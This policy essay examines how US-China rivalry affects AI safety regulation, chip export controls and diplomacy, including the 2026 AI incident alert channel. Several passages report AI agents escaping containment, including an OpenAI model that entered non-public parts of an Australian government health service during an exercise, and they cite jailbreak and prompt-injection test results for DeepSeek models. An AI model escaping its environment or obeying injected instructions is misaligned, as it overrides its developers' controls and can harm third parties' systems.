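If rivalry between great powers were the main thing weakening AI rules, countries outside the contest should have the strictest ones, and the European Union fits that pattern. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes of their AI agents, according to Reuters.

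American policy can evidently discourage regulation even in an allied country that isn't in an AI race, such as Britain. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and has indicated that such principles should come before a British law.

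Even the EU has moved to loosen some of its AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by up to 16 months. It wanted to cut costs for European businesses, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Worry about falling behind economically can lead to such a delay even when no hostile state is involved. The proposed delay also didn't cover the rules for frontier models.

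Four governments are too few to properly test whether rivalry changes what governments require, and they differ in many other ways. The EU has few frontier developers to lobby it and less to lose by regulating them. China's one-party state would want to control what chatbots say even if it had good relations with the United States.

### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

The argument about China deserves more weight if the rules would help China catch up. Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate this effect in 2025 for rules like California's. Testing whether a model could hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons might cost a company $25 million, compared with tens of billions for training a future model. People at AI companies told the blog's author that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and outside audits might add another 1%. If American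 developers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, a 2% cost would reduce their advantage to about 9.8 times.

By the same estimate, selling advanced chips to China freely could reduce the US advantage to about two times. Sacks opposed safety rules because of China, but he also worked to loosen limits on chip sales. Astral Codex Ten concludes that many people who warn about losing the race are defending a story about regulation rather than thinking carefully about China. Sacks's record is a fair reason for suspicion, but the blog supports safety rules and is not neutral. Sacks may also sincerely believe that the sales will make China dependent on American chips.

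A long wait before release would be a heavier burden than paperwork. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and every American developer holds back each finished model for 90 days while the government examines it. The American lead in public releases would shrink from six months to three. But American developers could train their next models during the wait, so China would get no closer to their best unreleased work. American developers would lose some revenue, and the army and hospitals might get useful systems later. The argument that regulation helps China catch up is therefore weak against SB 53 and somewhat stronger against the 90-day draft, though even that draft was voluntary. It would be strongest against a rule that made only American companies stop training.

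### Rules made in the name of security

Rivalry has also given officials a reason to test AI. Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The White House that issued the Action Plan opposed AI regulation but could support testing and research as defence. It argued that dangers found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, and told CAISI to test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. It also backed research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, arguing that the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict.

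The June 2026 order developed the same idea by making the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for early government review. It also lists protecting American technology from theft by adversaries among its aims. But an American model, Mythos, prompted the order, and banks and hospitals would need protection from such a model in criminal hands even if China were a close ally. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but accused the administration of redoing "something it hastily dismantled", so the order partly restored what the administration had removed.

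A rule justified by national security tends to cover the dangers that security agencies recognise. The NSA's test under the order measures a model's skill at cyberattacks and isn't designed to find out whether the model deceives its developers. The United States still leaves that question mostly to the companies' own frameworks and the voluntary accord.

Security agencies also work in secret. The NSA's test is classified, and the White House kept the details of the review framework confidential. In September 2026, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government reviews it, or what happens if a developer declines the review.

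## Do chip export controls make developers more or less careful?

Chip export controls are the restriction on AI that American governments have most clearly adopted because of China. They affect how much computing power Chinese developers have and how far ahead American developers are. Either effect could make developers more or less careful, even though the controls don't require any safety work.

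### Four years of controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then made slower versions for Chinese customers. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted those too, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require licences for chips going to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that this requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

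In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced that sending advanced chips anywhere in the world would require a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also covered some closed AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

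The Trump administration changed course more than once on direct chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, but it relented in July. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In return, China suspended new limits on its rare earth exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for sellers to get licences for a much better chip, Nvidia's H200. Officials had normally refused licences for such chips but would now consider each application. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include showing that American customers have enough supply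 and that the seller has checked who will use the chips.

An American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that it was preparing to allow limited H200 purchases to ease a shortage of computing power for training, but still aimed for self-sufficiency. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling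 AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in a foreign data centre. Now anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Direct sales to Chinese companies still need a licence, and the rule also requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule tightens the checks on factories that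 make chips for designers the US has not approved.

Smuggling is the main reason for the list of five countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip and the equipment around it draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, or ten times one company's H200 allowance. Their public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The records differ because China counts goods by where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that arrives through Malaysia still counts as Taiwanese. Servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. But some of the servers traded are ordinary ones, which the controls allow,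 and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on private data that the analysts' firm sells.

### Four possible effects on safety

Chip controls could affect safety effort in four ways, which would leave different traces.

| Possible effect | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A larger lead gives American developers time for safety | They test or pause for longer as the lead grows, and cite the lead as a reason |
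| China falls behind and gambles to catch up | Chinese developers rush out systems they barely understand soon after a tightening |
| Scarce chips squeeze safety tests in China | Chinese developers give safety a smaller share of their computing power after a tightening |
| Distrust blocks cooperation | Talks or joint safety work stop after a tightening |

More than one of these could happen at once. The controls might let OpenAI test for longer while leading DeepSeek to test less.

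### How much time does a lead buy?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. With a constant research speed, the time it needs to catch up is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

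where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. The follower gains 0.8 in its first month, and at that speed it would catch up in 7.5 months. Because it slows down, it needs almost 14.

In Gan's full example, where the follower's research speeds up over time, the leader could stop for 12 months before losing a six-month lead. Chip controls would lengthen that time by slowing the follower's own research. The table gives the risk of a catastrophe caused by either country.

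| Change to the follower | Time to catch up | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Learning from the leader halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that the argument for a lead depends on the leader using the extra weeks to pause for longer. Most of the benefit of restricting chips comes from that longer pause, and without it the restrictions lower the risk by only about one percentage point. Protecting the leader's research secrets helps more than restricting chips, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and a chip ban doesn't stop a Chinese researcher from reading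 an American paper or a spy from copying code.

The leader also has to spend its pause on safety research to reduce the risk substantially. If both countries race at full speed, the risk is 80%. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29% if the leader does safety research, but only to 71% if the leader gives all its computing power to customers. The 29% figure assumes that the follower stops being dangerous once the leader finishes. If the follower carries on to the same level of AI, the risk is 94% with a pause for safety research and 99% without one.

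*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason why a lead isn't enough. In its simple model, a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that limit. When a system is about to exceed it, the developer has to hold back, and competition makes that harder. A lead reduces the pressure from the country behind, but the developer still has to decide to wait.

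### Have American developers used their lead?

American developers have had much more computing power than Chinese developers throughout the period of controls. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had about ten times as much as China in 2025, and that this was worth one to two years of progress. If a lead alone made developers careful, we would expect American developers to have taken long pauses, but they have not.

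OpenAI took two short training pauses in 2026, lasting about 25 days in total, but it didn't attribute either to its lead over China. Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas supporters of this argument hope the lead will let developers slow down.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is a better example of a lead giving a developer time. The company first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. That delay was useful only because nobody was about to publish an equally capable model for criminals to download. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so chip controls helped if they kept those models further behind. However, the time went mainly into protecting other people's computers rather than making Mythos itself better aligned.

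A single American company also can't easily use a lead over China to slow down. If OpenAI is six months ahead of DeepSeek but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can pause for only a few weeks before Anthropic passes it. Gan treats the leader as a whole country that can decide to pause. The United States could do that only if a common rule bound its developers, and it has not passed one.

### Is China a dangerous laggard?

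In the race models, chip controls could make developers either more or less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals compete less when they know they are far apart, so a wide and visible gap could make the race less intense. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a hostile laggard cuts corners on safety if it is still capable enough to win.

China seems to be behind in AI but still able to compete. Its best models trail the best American ones by some months, but they are close enough that businesses around the world choose them. Controls tight enough to leave China hopelessly behind would be hard to enforce. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Chinese developers can also learn from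 American research without buying chips. The controls may therefore keep China behind but still in contention, which is the dangerous position in the model.

Hostility is the other condition, and China's behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit a government desperate to win. When the United States offered H200s, Beijing rationed them. A government that expected the next few months of AI development to decide who dominates the world would probably have bought every chip it could get and worried about its own chip industry later. It would also be odd for such a government to let its leading companies publish their best models for Americans to download. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as staying close behind America in models while putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster, and argues that few Chinese leaders expect superintelligence soon.

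That could change if Chinese leaders come to believe that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, because the same gap in computing power would then look much more threatening. They might order a rushed programme, possibly in secret. The chip controls would have made that programme less capable, but would also have given China a reason to think it could not catch up by ordinary means.

### Chinese developers' safety work

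Comparing Chinese developers' safety work before and after the controls is hard because there is almost no earlier work to examine. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, both started in 2023, after the first restrictions, and hardly any developer in any country had published a safety framework by then.

Chinese developers have since published more about safety, though they started from almost nothing. Zhipu AI joined American and European companies in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models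 against it and found that none had crossed a red line.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with very little information about safety. It added a safety evaluation when *Nature* published a paper on the model in September 2025. DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and safer when combined with the filters in its own service. Peer reviewers had asked for more detail, which may partly explain the addition. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised DeepSeek's grade from an F in July 2025 to a D that December. This evidence doesn't suggest that safety work collapsed as the United States tightened its controls, but publishing a commitment takes far fewer resources than carrying out long tests.

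Tests by outsiders have produced less favourable results. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking concentrated on the model's abilities and on political censorship. In 2026 independent researchers found that a newer model, Kimi K2.5, refused dangerous requests about weapons less often than American models of similar ability.

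CAISI and the bureau that restricts chip sales are both part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and campaigns for chip controls. He said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had done worse than any other model in a test about biological weapons. The Shanghai laboratory has the opposite interest. These interests don't make any of the results false, and CAISI described its methods in detail, but they could influence which risks evaluators test and which models they compare. It would help if American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests on the same models.

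Weak safeguards may have more to do with open release, or with a company's priorities, than with a shortage of chips. In January 2025 the American company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked 4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 14%. Meta had as many chips as it could pay for, and it published Llama for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1. The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation, since Meta and xAI, which has one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, also received a D in December 2025.

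Open release also makes the comparison with closed models unfair in one respect. CAISI tested copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek runs around its service. That is the right way to measure the risk from a criminal who downloads the model, but it leaves out some of the safety work that protects ordinary users. The export controls may also encourage open release, because a company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can still win them by letting them run the model on their own machines. Nobody has shown that this is why Chinese companies publish their models, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given other reasons, such as attracting talented researchers.

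### Would a shortage of chips reduce testing?

The cost of testing gives some idea of how strong the pressure to cut it could be. Astral Codex Ten estimates that tests of the most dangerous capabilities cost $25 million, which is about 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget. A developer with a tenth of that budget would spend 1% on the same tests, a larger share but not enough to force it to drop them.

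DeepSeek is a smaller company, and its limited testing could reflect a small budget rather than a shortage of chips. It reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. The same $25 million of tests would have cost more than four times as much as that run. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the chip ban was, which supports the shortage explanation. But he was talking about building models and didn't mention safety.

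The most relevant staff account comes from Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026 Lin said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. This shortage would presumably limit safety research along with other research. No one at a Chinese developer seems to have said publicly that the company shortened or cancelled a safety test because it lacked chips. But employees have good reasons not to say so, since it would embarrass their employer and the government.

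Chinese law requires companies that offer chatbots to the public in China to test them, mostly for forbidden content, whether or not they have enough chips. A shortage would be more likely to affect voluntary tests, such as those for deception or for help with weapons. Chinese developers don't publish how much computing power they use for either kind of testing, so outsiders can't check whether shortages have this effect.

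The November 2026 rule is too recent to have had a visible effect, but it could provide a better test than the earlier rules. Companies that rent chips in Malaysia may lose a lot of computing power at once in early 2027. If they then release models with less testing, while Chinese developers that never relied on foreign data centres continue as before, the shortage would be a good explanation. American officials could reduce this danger in advance by exempting safety tests from the rule, as they did for systems that recommend products and videos, though inspectors would need a way to check that a "test" wasn't a training run.

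### Do the controls prevent cooperation?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Chip controls could contribute to distrust between the two governments, but they haven't stopped them from talking. China signed an international declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England two weeks after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the United States announced its new rule in November 2026 as Trump was preparing to meet Xi, and that the two leaders discussed AI anyway. The controls may have made such talks less productive, but it is hard to tell what the governments would have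 agreed to without them.

In one respect, unequal computing power could make it easier for countries to agree to a pause. Each country needs time to react if it catches the other cheating. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up by cheating if it has less computing power than the leader, but only 4.4 months if it has the same amount. Deterring it in the second case takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Smuggling reduces this advantage because inspectors can't monitor chips they don't know about.

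The leader could also trade access for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the country behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology in exchange. A government that has restricted chip exports could offer access to chips in a similar deal. That offer was probably more attractive in 2022 than it is now. Beijing was slow to accept H200s even without safety conditions attached, and it will need American chips less as its own industry improves.

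## What has diplomacy between rival states done for technical safety?

A deal trading chips for restraint would need some trust between Washington and Beijing, but perhaps not much. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for most of the Cold War and still cooperated on safety several times. Some of that cooperation changed how people built or operated dangerous machines.

### Cooperation between Cold War enemies

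In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons. The Americans explained the principle of the locks but kept the designs secret. They hoped the Soviet Union would copy the idea, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have killed millions of Americans. The race models predict this kind of sharing whenever enmity is below 1.

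The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons, but nobody knows how much American openness contributed to that decision. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about disobedient officers, and because they didn't publish how many weapons had locks, there is no good measure of the change. Calmer relations can't have caused the speech, because relations had rarely been worse.

In the 1963 test ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and all three moved their tests underground. Earlier tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air of the northern hemisphere, and the level began to fall soon after the treaty. The treaty clearly changed how developers tested a weapon, and it protected the public from fallout. But it didn't make the weapons themselves any safer, and the two superpowers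 carried out more than 1,000 further tests.

Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed more to the 1963 test ban treaty than friendship did, though President Kennedy made a conciliatory speech two months before the signing. The treaty also avoided the hardest question, which was inspections. A ban on all tests would have required them, and the Americans wanted at least seven a year while the Soviet Union offered three. A ban on tests in the air needed no inspectors, because each side could detect those explosions from far away.

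American and Soviet warships used to harass each other by steering dangerously close or pointing their guns. Soviet ships scraped the same American destroyer on two consecutive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks the next year, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which banned mock attacks, introduced special signals and required the navies to review incidents every year. By a commonly cited count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s.

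Better relations in the early 1970s helped get the naval agreement signed, but they can't fully explain the drop in incidents. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were bad again, yet the navies were still meeting and incidents remained less common than before the agreement. The agreement dealt with one narrow problem and left it to naval officers, which seems to have protected the agreement from other disputes.

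Engineers made the most detailed changes for Apollo-Soyuz, the 1975 mission in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz held ordinary air. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness. The Americans therefore built an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz by about a third while the craft were docked. Soviet engineers also made more fire-resistant flight suits and told NASA why three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971.

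Relations had already calmed when President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, approved the mission. They did so at the summit where their countries signed the naval agreement, after the race to the Moon had ended. Joint flights stopped when relations worsened, but a docking system derived from the mission's later connected American shuttles to the Russian space station Mir.

All of these arrangements concerned organisations that took orders from a government. An admiral who signs an agreement can order captains to obey it. A promise from President Trump to President Xi wouldn't by itself change OpenAI's tests, because the company would have to agree, or a law or government contract would have to require the change.

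### From Geneva to a two-year gap

At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August they agreed to hold a second round at an appropriate time, but it didn't take place while President Biden was in office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made such a commitment with the United States before. But American policy had required a human in that decision since at least 2022, and neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the agreement probably required little change from either. It covered nuclear command, not the models that companies sell. No developer is known to have changed a test, a safeguard or a release because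 of the talks in Geneva or Lima.

Trump then took office and escalated a trade war with China, and the formal talks on AI did not resume in 2025. The two countries discussed AI again at the Beijing summit in May 2026, two years after Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities a month earlier, so a new shared danger may have done as much to revive the talks as any easing of tensions.

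### The proposal for incident alerts

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials left chip export controls out of the proposal. This made the proposal narrow, like the naval agreement, and gave the two sides less to disagree about.

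China accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The two countries created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

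The announcements set no testing standard and no limit on what developers may build. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An alert could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake it for an American government attack and retaliate. A quick message could explain that it was an accident and help them stop the model. Something similar has already happened to a friendly country. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics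 service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

For the message to arrive in time, several people have to act quickly:

1. The developer notices that its model has escaped.
2. It tells its own government.
3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They contact the other government, and someone there answers.
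5. The other government believes them.

OpenAI noticed its September escape within minutes, but the state laws give developers days to report serious incidents, and those reports go to state officials. If Washington wants to warn Beijing within hours, it will need a faster way to hear from companies. A duty to report that quickly might be the first change the channel causes inside a developer, and it could lead companies to monitor their models more closely.

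The United States and China have struggled to communicate in past crises. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. These episodes support the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

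Governments have written notification rules for other technologies. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to keep improving their own safeguards, but the agreement can't have caused the Pentagon's strict limits on accidental explosions, which were set three years earlier. After Soviet officials were slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention about reporting nuclear accidents. It covers radioactive releases that could cross a border and affect safety in another country.

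The AI channel has no such public definition. EconoTimes notes that the two governments haven't said which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It is unclear whether the escape in September would have qualified, since the agent reached only a public chatbot but got past a barrier that OpenAI relied on. A high threshold would leave out many near misses that other developers could learn from, but lowering it might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them.

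### After the Washington summit

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the two governments' discussions have come to technical safety, because a good test from one country's evaluators could also find faults in the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This second agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement,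 which covered only nuclear weapons.

China's account is less specific. Xiong (2026) reproduces it from the state news agency Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the public summary of the dialogue |
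| Minimum guardrails | Trump said the leaders agreed | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

The Chinese wording doesn't contradict Bessent, and Xi may have agreed to more in private. But an agreement that only one government describes is hard to enforce, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance. Even a precise rule would apply first to armed forces, and a developer would have to change its product only if a military customer asked for a way to keep a person in charge.

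By early December there was no public report that the incident channel was working, or that officials had held the November dialogue as a separate meeting, though either could have happened without being reported. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Nobody has publicly linked a change in a developer's tests, safeguards or release dates to the US-China talks. This is still weak evidence that the talks don't affect safety, because only ten weeks have passed since the Washington summit and the naval agreement took four years to negotiate. But the talks can't explain the precautions some developers took in 2026, because OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents and Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the Beijing summit.

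### What each side fears

Chinese officials worry that the United States will use safety as a reason to hold China back. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that stop other countries from developing AI. If both countries accepted a limit on training more powerful models today, American developers would stay ahead, and China would have to trust that the limit was meant to prevent accidents.

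China made the same complaint about the 1963 test ban, calling the treaty a fraud that would protect the monopoly of countries that already had nuclear weapons. It exploded its first bomb the following year. The suspicion was partly justified, because Kennedy hoped the treaty would hinder China's bomb programme, and his negotiator sounded out Soviet leaders about acting against it together. The treaty also reduced fallout, so an agreement can improve safety and contain a rival at the same time.

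Bessent has given Chinese officials some reasons to be suspicious. In May he said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of America's lead. In November he praised the agreement on military decisions, but in the same interview he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. If China's leaders conclude that every safety proposal comes with a new restriction, they may refuse useful proposals.

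Even so, China has treated the talks as more than a trap. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China's stance could reflect sincere concern, or it could be an easy way for the country that is behind to slow the leader down.

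American officials fear that they could lose their lead by holding talks. They accuse Chinese companies of stealing American AI technology, and Bessent says that attackers are using Chinese models to break into computers. A full account of an American accident could help Chinese engineers understand how a secret model works or help Chinese spies find networks that are easy to enter, so American developers might report as little as possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

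Both sides could probably share some kinds of safety knowledge at little risk, as McNaughton did when he described the locks but not their designs. An engineer can keep a model's training methods secret and still explain that it escaped through a gap in a network filter. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are harder to share, because the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

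### Agreements among many countries

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Independent checks could change how developers test if governments made them compulsory, but the compact is only a proposal and Trump has just rejected global rules.

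Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva took a small step toward rules on autonomous weapons on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion. The step does not yet require weapons makers to change their testing. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts now have two years to write a text, which may or may not be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

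International diplomacy has already changed what some AI developers do, but mostly through summits that American allies organised. In May 2024, a week after the US-China talks in Geneva, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published their first frameworks shortly before it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks, so the promise added nothing in their case. Meta later received a D grade for safety, which suggests that publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much effort.

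Outside testing is a more substantial change. In November 2023, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit and the United States announced its own, which later became CAISI. A year later the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley, but Chinese evaluators took no part in those tests.

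## Does diplomacy count as an indirect alignment intervention?

Whether diplomacy counts depends partly on what "alignment" means. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) defines it narrowly as getting AI systems to try to do what people want. This definition excludes diplomacy, because persuading two governments to slow down doesn't change what any system is trying to do.

Christiano also offers a way to include diplomacy. The extra burden of making an AI system aligned is called the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises his two ways of dealing with it: reduce the tax by finding methods that are easier to align, or get developers to bear it, for example by helping them coordinate. An agreement between governments could do the second. In this broad sense, diplomacy is an indirect alignment intervention if it makes aligned systems more likely by changing developers'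 incentives or giving them more time.

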